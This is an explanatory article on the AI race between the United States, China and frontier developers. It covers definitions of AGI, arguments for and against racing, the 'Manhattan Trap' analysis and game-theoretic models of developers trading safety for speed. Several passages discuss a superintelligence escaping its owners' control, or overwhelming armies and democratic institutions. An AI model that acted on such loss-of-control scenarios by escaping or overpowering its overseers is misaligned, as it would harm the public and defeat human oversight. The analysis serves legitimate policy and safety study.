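# Competition between states and AI developers, and early national security planning for transformative AI

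## Who competes, and what they compete for

A handful of governments and companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to change how economies grow and how states fight. The United States and China treat each other as their main rival. The leading companies, most of them American, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Governments have also begun to plan for how such systems could affect national security, although companies build the most capable ones and often know more about them than governments do. Much of the debate is about whether the competitors should hurry, and people reach opposite conclusions partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the same few terms to mean different things.

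### The vocabulary

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than the alternatives, so his definition specifies the size of the effect but not the kind of machine that produces it. Forecasters have since tried to make the idea measurable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives two common yardsticks, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

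Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. This wording is a compromise, and each company has its own definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three. OpenAI's is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Microsoft describes the common view of AGI as the point where AI matches people at all tasks. A system could meet OpenAI's definition years before it meets Microsoft's. The definitions also don't specify whether the system has to match an average person or the best person at each task. Other definitions don't start from a list of tasks. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, contrasts OpenAI's economic test with researcher François Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently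 a system learns, and Anthropic's, which is based on how much AI speeds up research.

The confusion became very visible in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed researchers who placed AGI's arrival before or after the announcement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds that it has not come, because a truly general system would not need the whole internet to learn.

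Definitions of AGI matter to the argument about racing because each one puts the finish line in a different place. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when society measurably changes. The gaps can be long or short. Productivity gains from electricity took two to four decades to appear in American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Two people can therefore accept the same forecast and still disagree about racing. Someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that automates AI research will care a great deal about who has it first, even by a few months, while someone who thinks of it as useful labour spread through an economy will care more about who adopts it well. Survey answers also depend on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date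 for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The route usually described in the literature is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Whether anyone will build superintelligence remains contested.

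A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A California State Assembly analysis describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. California has also put the term into law, in SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the statute covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and it puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

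A race is competition in which each side speeds up because it expects to gain by arriving first or lose by arriving second. Competition on price or reliability need not be a race in this sense. Even specialists use the word loosely. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, do not share a definition of "race", and the editors did not impose one. The editors also cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

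First-mover advantage is the gain that goes to whoever reaches a capability first. It may last, for instance if the first capable system helps its owner pull further ahead, or it may be brief if rivals can copy or steal the result. Much of the case for racing depends on how long the advantage lasts.

### Three relations, and the actors in them

States compete with one another over AI, and the US government describes this competition as a race. The title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with "Winning the Race", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at which several speakers said that AGI plays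 a smaller part in Chinese strategy than in American, and that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries.

Competition among companies may be a stronger force than competition between states. Several speakers at the same meeting argued that rivalry among the frontier developers sets the pace and that governments react to it. If they are right, a policy aimed only at the Chinese or US government would leave much of the competitive pressure in place.

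Governments also depend on companies they do not control. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The comparison is rough because it leaves out military research, but no plausible defence figure would close the gap. A dispute that began in late 2025 over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons showed this dependence. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's model, Claude, was supporting American military operations in Iran. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command, although its interests and those of the technology firms do not always coincide.

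The three relations influence one another. A company can use rivalry between states to bargain with its own government. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed particular regulations, including rules on copyrighted training material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose strongest models trail the American ones by some months. All of these companies need advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. The European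 Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are middle powers, and each hopes to hold part of the supply chain so that it depends less on Washington and Beijing. The government bodies most relevant to what follows are the White House, Congress, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and two testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute.

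### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. The evaluator METR had estimated nearly five hours at the 50% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of December 2025. AI also does a growing share of the research that produces the next AI. OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself", and Rendall and colleagues see AI engineers' use of coding agents as an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle described above. The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,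 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that the company attributed the proposed proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. Outsiders, including governments, therefore tend to learn late what the most advanced models can do.

### Why competition matters before the prize exists

Competition over transformative AI has effects before anyone possesses it, because companies and governments are already making important decisions based on what they expect.

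*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that first-mover dynamics push frontier developers to spend more on research than they would if competition were less fierce. It adds that competition can also encourage investment in safety where customers notice the difference, because a safer product is then also a better one. But it argues that developers neglect research into rare catastrophes, which no customer can check for. Miles Brundage writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies already cut corners on both security and safety.

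Competition encourages secrecy. The most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability, according to Sarma and colleagues, is the degree to which AI automates AI research. Only the developers can measure this well, and a developer that fears its rivals has reason not to share the results. Alliances are also at stake. Middle powers are now deciding whose chips and models to build on, and Segal warns that foreign partners may come to distrust American technology if the US government politicises its dealings with its AI companies.

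This competition rests on expectations about AI that could be wrong. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys of researchers taken a year apart, which suggests that neither forecast was firm. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman have argued that debates about AI strategy often hide their assumptions. The UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of their article, lists three: whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence or stays uneven, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption. A government that is wrong about any of these may spend years preparing for the wrong kind of competition.

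A mistaken belief can do harm even if the feared capability never arrives. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology. If a government thinks its rival is about to gain the means to disarm it, it may attack first, even if those means are fanciful. Rendall and colleagues also see a danger in the opposite error. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

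### Equilibrium and externality

The literature on racing often uses two ideas from economics, which one example can illustrate. A line of drivers on a foggy road is heading for a ferry that has room for half of them. A driver who speeds up gains places in the queue. If everyone speeds up, they arrive in much the same order, but the road is far more dangerous. Still, no driver does better by slowing down alone, because that driver would miss the ferry and still be surrounded by fast cars.

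Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and this one could persist even if every driver would prefer that they all slow down. It can shift if circumstances change. Drivers would slow down for their own sake in thick enough fog, or if numbered tickets handed out at the start of the road fixed their places in line, so that driving faster gained them nothing.

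An externality is a harm or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others. A speeding driver, for example, considers the risk of wrecking their own car but not the danger to everyone else. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from one AI developer's speed that falls on others.

An AI catastrophe might reach a developer who held back just as surely as the one who caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this changes the case for waiting. In ordinary business, a prudent firm delays a risky and irreversible investment because it alone bears the loss if the investment fails. When failure would hit everyone, waiting no longer protects the firm, and the fear of being beaten pushes it to move first. This conclusion depends on how the players rate the two outcomes, especially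 whether they really think coming second would be about as bad as disaster.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence about racing is indirect, because nobody can rerun the contest for transformative AI and compare the results. Formal models, such as Gan's, derive what self-interested players would do under stated assumptions. They can show which assumption a conclusion depends on, but not whether that assumption is true. Laboratory experiments put real people into a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is evidence about how people respond to such incentives, but a board of directors or a cabinet may behave quite differently from volunteers in an experiment.

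Crisis exercises involve people closer to those who would make the decisions. Officials and experts play through a scripted emergency, and the organisers learn which options they choose and which plans are missing. But the script shapes the answers. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Surveys cover more people, but they record what people believe, not what they would do under pressure.

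Earlier weapons races are useful evidence because the stakes were real and the outcomes are known, but there were few of them, and atomic bombs, unlike AI, are not commercial products. The conduct of today's developers and governments is the most direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. A company that shortens its safety testing may be reacting to a rival or to its own investors, and its public explanation may be meant to gain a competitive advantage.

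## The arguments for and against racing

Some of the most influential arguments for racing come from people who think advanced AI is dangerous. They accept that a hurried project could go badly wrong, but they want their own country to hurry because they expect a worse outcome if a rival gets there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that Washington has loosened export controls, whereas he expected security to tighten. But officials and company leaders have reused many steps of the essay's argument in later statements.

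### The case for racing

The argument for racing starts with military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on rivalry between states, Aschenbrenner describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could make a century of progress in military technology in under a decade. He compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly enough.

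The Gulf War shows that a large technological gap can decide a war, but whether a short lead in AI would open such a gap depends on how fast an army can turn inventions into working weapons. Aschenbrenner grants that there may be "many frictions", but he expects superintelligence to defeat even nuclear deterrence. In his account, better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable missiles before launch, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors.

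He also thinks China has a clear way to compete once the Communist Party takes AGI seriously. When he wrote, Chinese factories could already make usable AI chips, though perhaps at two to three times Nvidia's cost for the same performance. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American companies led in algorithms, but he considered their security so weak that China could steal the algorithms or a finished model.

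Aschenbrenner cares who wins the race because of what a dictatorship could do with advanced AI. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A robotic police force would not refuse, and AI surveillance could find every dissenter, so the regime might last indefinitely. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he prefers democracies because they can still correct their mistakes.

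A lead would also help with safety. The developer of the first superintelligence may need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to move much of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them trustworthy and controllable. A country two years ahead could do this, while a country two months ahead would be afraid to pause at all. Under this proposal, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on who may build such systems.

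A national lead gives developers time for safety only if the companies inside the country stop racing each other, because a company a year ahead of China may be just weeks ahead of an American competitor. Aschenbrenner addresses this problem in *IV. The Project*, which predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will bring the leading labs into a project it leads. He expects such a project to guard secrets better than start-ups can, and to put superintelligence under a lawful chain of command instead of a chief executive. He isn't confident that a government would handle the safety decisions well, but he thinks private companies would probably do worse.

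Officials have since adopted the goal of winning, though they don't all define it the same way. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay that opposes the policy, quotes President Trump as saying that America started the AI race and "is going to win it". David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, defined winning by market share, so that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and loses if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. Kahl and Mitre quote him in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, where they argue that being first to AGI may not be decisive because advanced models are becoming easier to get. Market share could matter a great deal without giving anyone the military dominance that Aschenbrenner describes.

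Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, gives a detailed company version of this argument. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months. Like Aschenbrenner, it fears a neck-and-neck race, in which companies would release models sooner with fewer precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. But it describes the competition as a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. One of its examples is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. That danger would be serious even if the advantage lasted only a few months and didn't decide a war.

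Much of what Anthropic recommends would slow AI development in China without changing its speed in America. The company wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. A person can therefore want a longer lead without wanting a race in the strict sense. Anthropic's chief executive took roughly this position in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast was reckless, and that developers must slow the improvement of capabilities. He also asked Washington in the essay not to sell powerful AI chips to China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold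 War script*.

### Five premises

Without the details, the argument for racing rests on five claims. The rival in them can be a state or a company.

1. Whoever arrives first gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. The rival will race whatever the other side does.
3. A leader can spend its lead on safety.
4. Racing widens the lead, and theft or copying does not erase it.
5. The winner stays in control of the system and of the people who run it.

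The argument for racing doesn't always need all five premises in full strength. For premise 2, for example, it is often enough that a government thinks its rival might race, even if it isn't sure, and that being caught unprepared would be a disaster.

Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. A leader that spends a month on safety gives its rival a month to catch up, so racing has to add more to the lead than the leader intends to spend on safety. A company that gains six months by skipping tests, and then spends six months on those tests, ends up with the same lead it started with. Aschenbrenner's premise 4 is also conditional, because in 2024 he thought theft would erase the American lead unless the companies became far more secure. He therefore treats the premise as something governments must bring about.

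Premises 1 and 5 are also in tension, because the more powerful a person expects AI to be, the harder it is to take control of it for granted. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

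### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford build an argument on this tension. They start from two assumptions that they think a race to superintelligence requires, without defending either. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, meaning a sudden leap in capability large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should expect racing to end badly, in one of three ways.

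The first risk is that racing could provoke a war. Nuclear states avoid attacking each other because each could still retaliate after being hit. Beijing would see a project that promised to remove China's ability to retaliate as a threat to its existence, and would have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that a limited attack would not bring full retaliation. Other strategists have proposed a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

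Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing country could escape this danger and reject them all. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the country would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, but a project of this size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or its rivals might not attack because they expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has any margin for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the work has more reason to attack.

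The reply to the first escape leaves out the case where a country races because its rival has not yet recognised the importance of AGI but soon will. This is close to what Aschenbrenner recommends. He writes that China will mobilise once it recognises that importance, and he wants the lead built before then. The escape would still apply in few cases, because a crash programme might itself alert the rival.

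The next danger is that the winner loses control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that if AI does confer a decisive advantage, as assumed, loss of control becomes both worse and more likely. It is worse because a system able to overwhelm the armies of great powers could also overwhelm its owner's. It is more likely because a decisive system would have to surpass every other advanced AI system as well as every army, which implies extremely fast improvement, perhaps through AI that automates AI research. Methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones. A race would add to the problem by moving people and computing power from work on control to work on capability.

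Even a state that won the race and kept control of its system could lose its democracy. The few people in command of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign states. A shorter version of the argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), raises the question of how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled a superintelligence, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. The speed and secrecy of a race would also keep the public out of decisions about how to divide this power.

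Aschenbrenner has the same worry about companies. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he trusts the laws and habits that have kept the American military under civilian control for centuries. But he says himself that those habits depend partly on officers refusing illegal orders. In his account of dictatorship, a robotic army obeys whoever commands it, which could remove that check. Amodei has a related concern about his own industry. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

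### Why cooperation might work

A race could be unavoidable even if it would be disastrous for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it fears that the other will. This game has two equilibria, one in which both sides race and one in which neither does.

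Their example gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper matches these scores only if the column player's score comes first.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from holding back, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they say that treaty verification need not be perfect. Each side only needs to believe that the probability of the other holding back is above the threshold, and the threshold is lower the worse a race would be for both.

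The threshold also depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. The example favors cooperation by making that outcome only one point worse than a mutual race, although Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone is worth −20 instead of 0, and nothing else changes, *p* has to exceed 21/29, or about 72 percent. The game is still a trust dilemma, but cooperation then requires a lot of trust.

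Katzke and Futerman draw on political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that they weaken the inspected state. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this balance is easiest to strike when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and the technology isn't yet integrated into the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, so a treaty covering all of it is unlikely. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering only superintelligence could work, because such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet.

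The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out is the weak point in this argument. Frontier developers need advanced chips to serve customers as well as to train new models, as Anthropic notes, so a very large data centre is not by itself evidence of a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training sites apart from the computers that run military AI. They concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

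### What if the advantage is gradual?

The inference in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on superintelligence being decisive, or at least on governments believing that it will be. Katzke and Futerman say they chose superintelligence because it gives the clearest case. The country that gains most from AGI might be the one that spreads it best through its economy, regardless of who built it first. If transformative AI arrived gradually, like the industrial revolution, other states would have time to keep up. A leader might still pull away through small gains that add up, but Katzke and Futerman doubt it, because rivals would see the result coming and could interfere long before it arrived, and because slow gains tend to spread across borders.

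If advantages are gradual, the three dangers shrink by different amounts. A state that can hope to catch up has much less reason to bomb a data centre, though a government that wrongly expects a decisive leap might still attack. Losing control of a system weaker than an army would be less catastrophic, and engineers would have longer to develop safeguards, but competitors would still be under pressure to cut testing. The danger of a coup at home falls sharply, but the danger of automated surveillance falls less because a government doesn't need military supremacy to watch its own citizens.

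Gradual progress would remove much of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe, but also much of their reason for optimism about a treaty. Such progress would come through the general-purpose systems that businesses and armies already use, which they think a treaty cannot cover.

The argument for a crash programme still fails, because it also assumed that whoever arrived first could keep the prize. But these points are compatible with the long contest that Anthropic describes, in which being months ahead is useful and nobody can win outright. Katzke and Futerman allow for such a contest. Their argument is about a race to superintelligence, which they distinguish from the long-standing American policy of keeping a general technological lead over China.

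### How defenders of racing reply

Defenders of racing can accept that it is dangerous and still argue that a world under authoritarian control would be worse. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that supports this reply. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a catastrophe that threatens human survival, it will build, because building carries the lower risk.

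This conclusion depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad, which the physicist Arthur Compton did not do. When he considered whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The calculation also leaves out the chance that racing starts a war, and it treats the 20 percent as fixed. If an agreement with inspections brought that figure below 10 percent, the same government would hold back from racing.

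Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed. He thinks it depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, and whether they are willing to hold one back. This supports the view that a careful leader is safer than a careless one, but it also means that a careful leader can raise its own risk by hurrying.

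Another reply is that rivals can cheat on agreements. Aschenbrenner argues that when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have changed little. If both had given up all their warheads, the first to rebuild a few would have gained an enormous advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble total disarmament if a few months' lead were decisive, because a cheater could reach superintelligence before anyone reacted.

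Both sides in this dispute can reason correctly and disagree only about the payoffs, chiefly how much a state would value winning alone. Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer only 2 points because they expect its victory to bring war, loss of control or tyranny. Someone who accepts premise 5, that the winner stays in control, and who also discounts the risk of war, might give it 12. Racing would then be the best choice whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* frames the contest this way in its title. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds dangers that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and loss of control, to models of the race. He finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

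The most common reply in politics is that restraint by one side gives the other the lead. Leavy (2026) made this argument against Amodei's September essay in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China's commerce ministry also rejected the essay and, according to Stan, called the plan a Cold War script. This does not prove that China would refuse every form of mutual restraint, because Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a request to cut off China's supply of chips.

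Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The estimate doesn't cover a halt to development, but most people who discuss a halt want a mutual one, and even the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign. A report of July 2026, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), likewise proposes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would stretch the path to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The objection that restraint would give up the lead is strong against a country that stops alone. It is weaker against modest safety rules, and against a mutual pause it becomes the objection that the other side might cheat.

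Defenders and critics also disagree about when to negotiate. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both expect China to bargain more seriously when the United States is well ahead. Katzke and Futerman think a growing lead might provoke an attack, so they want an agreement before anyone is close to winning. Several proposals fall between these positions. Kahl and Mitre want narrow cooperation on safety alongside intense competition. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jake Sullivan described the later Biden policy as "compete like hell" combined with constant diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September 2026 talks on AI to define urgent safety concerns and share research. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and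 colleagues (2026) argue that people will keep meaningful control over their future only if rival powers remain stable enough to build the institutions for it.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Tal Feldman try to assume less. In "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), they turn the assumptions they see hidden in debates about AI strategy into three questions: how fast AI will progress, how easily it can be copied, and what China's aims are. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and the right policy depends on which one is real. In the table, "bounded" progress means AI that is impressive but uneven and eventually limited.

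| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States should mainly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project, and manage shared risks with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect its lead and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
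| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide whether to push ahead, and use any brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and adopt AI quickly at home and abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Innovate at China's pace and spread American systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default worldwide |

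World 1 is the only world that comes close to the situation Aschenbrenner describes, and the only one in which Sullivan and Feldman suggest that Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. Even there, they think an agreement to hold back would be plausible, though fragile. They consider a deal somewhat more workable in World 3, where superintelligence is easy to copy, because both governments would fear its spread to terrorists and rogue states. Easy copying can also weaken the case for racing by shortening the winner's advantage.

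Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the most likely world as a base case, test each policy against it, and then check how much damage the policy would do in the other worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change, such as how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities or how much China invests in frontier models, and officials would revise the odds of each world. This approach favours policies that a government can reverse.

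A government's actions can also change which world it is in. Export controls may make catching up harder. In World 2, an American breakthrough would probably cause China to start racing almost immediately, turning World 2 into World 1. China's behaviour is then partly a response to American behaviour, and a strategist who treats it as fixed is assuming premise 2.

The three questions cover only some of the premises. The pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up bear on whether the first to arrive gains a lasting advantage and whether copying erases it. China's strategy bears on whether the rival will race. None of the questions covers whether a leader would use its lead for safety, or whether it could control what it built. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage within each world. They suggest that if superintelligence came within reach, a new question could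 distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. For Katzke and Futerman, that question has to come first, because the answer determines whether winning World 1 is worth anything.

### What could test the premises

No single kind of evidence is relevant to all five premises, and some findings that would weaken them are easier to obtain than others.

| Premise | Evidence that could test it | A finding that would weaken it |
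|---|---|---|
| 1. The first to arrive gains a large and lasting advantage | How long leads lasted in AI and in earlier weapons races; how quickly new models become military or economic strength | Rivals match each breakthrough before the leader can exploit it |
| 2. The rival will race whatever the other side does | The rival's spending, chip purchases and official plans; its response to offers of restraint | The rival speeds up or slows down in response to the other side |
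| 3. A leader can spend its lead on safety | Experiments on how leaders and followers behave; what leading companies did with their time | Leaders keep racing even when well ahead |
| 4. Racing widens the lead, and theft or copying does not erase it | The measured gap between leaders and followers over time; records of theft and distillation | Faster work by the leader also speeds up its followers |
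| 5. The winner stays in control of the system and of those who run it | Tests of control over the most capable models; crisis exercises; how well laws and institutions restrain the people in command | Developers cannot reliably stop their own systems, or nobody can overrule the developers |

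## Formal models of competition between companies

Several researchers have modelled the race between AI developers as a mathematical game in which each company weighs the gain from winning against the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. The modeller assumes a level of danger, then calculates how much risk self-interested companies would accept and what would make them accept less. These models are therefore useful for assessing premise 3, that a leader can use its lead to work on safety.

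### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

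A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where the enmity *e* runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). The maximum skill level *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is small, the teams are almost equally skilled and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the chance of disaster is higher by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

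*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, *s* is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams would choose 1/5, for an 80 percent chance. A cut in safety helps a team's chances just as much as before, but with more teams it is less likely to win and have to live with the consequences.

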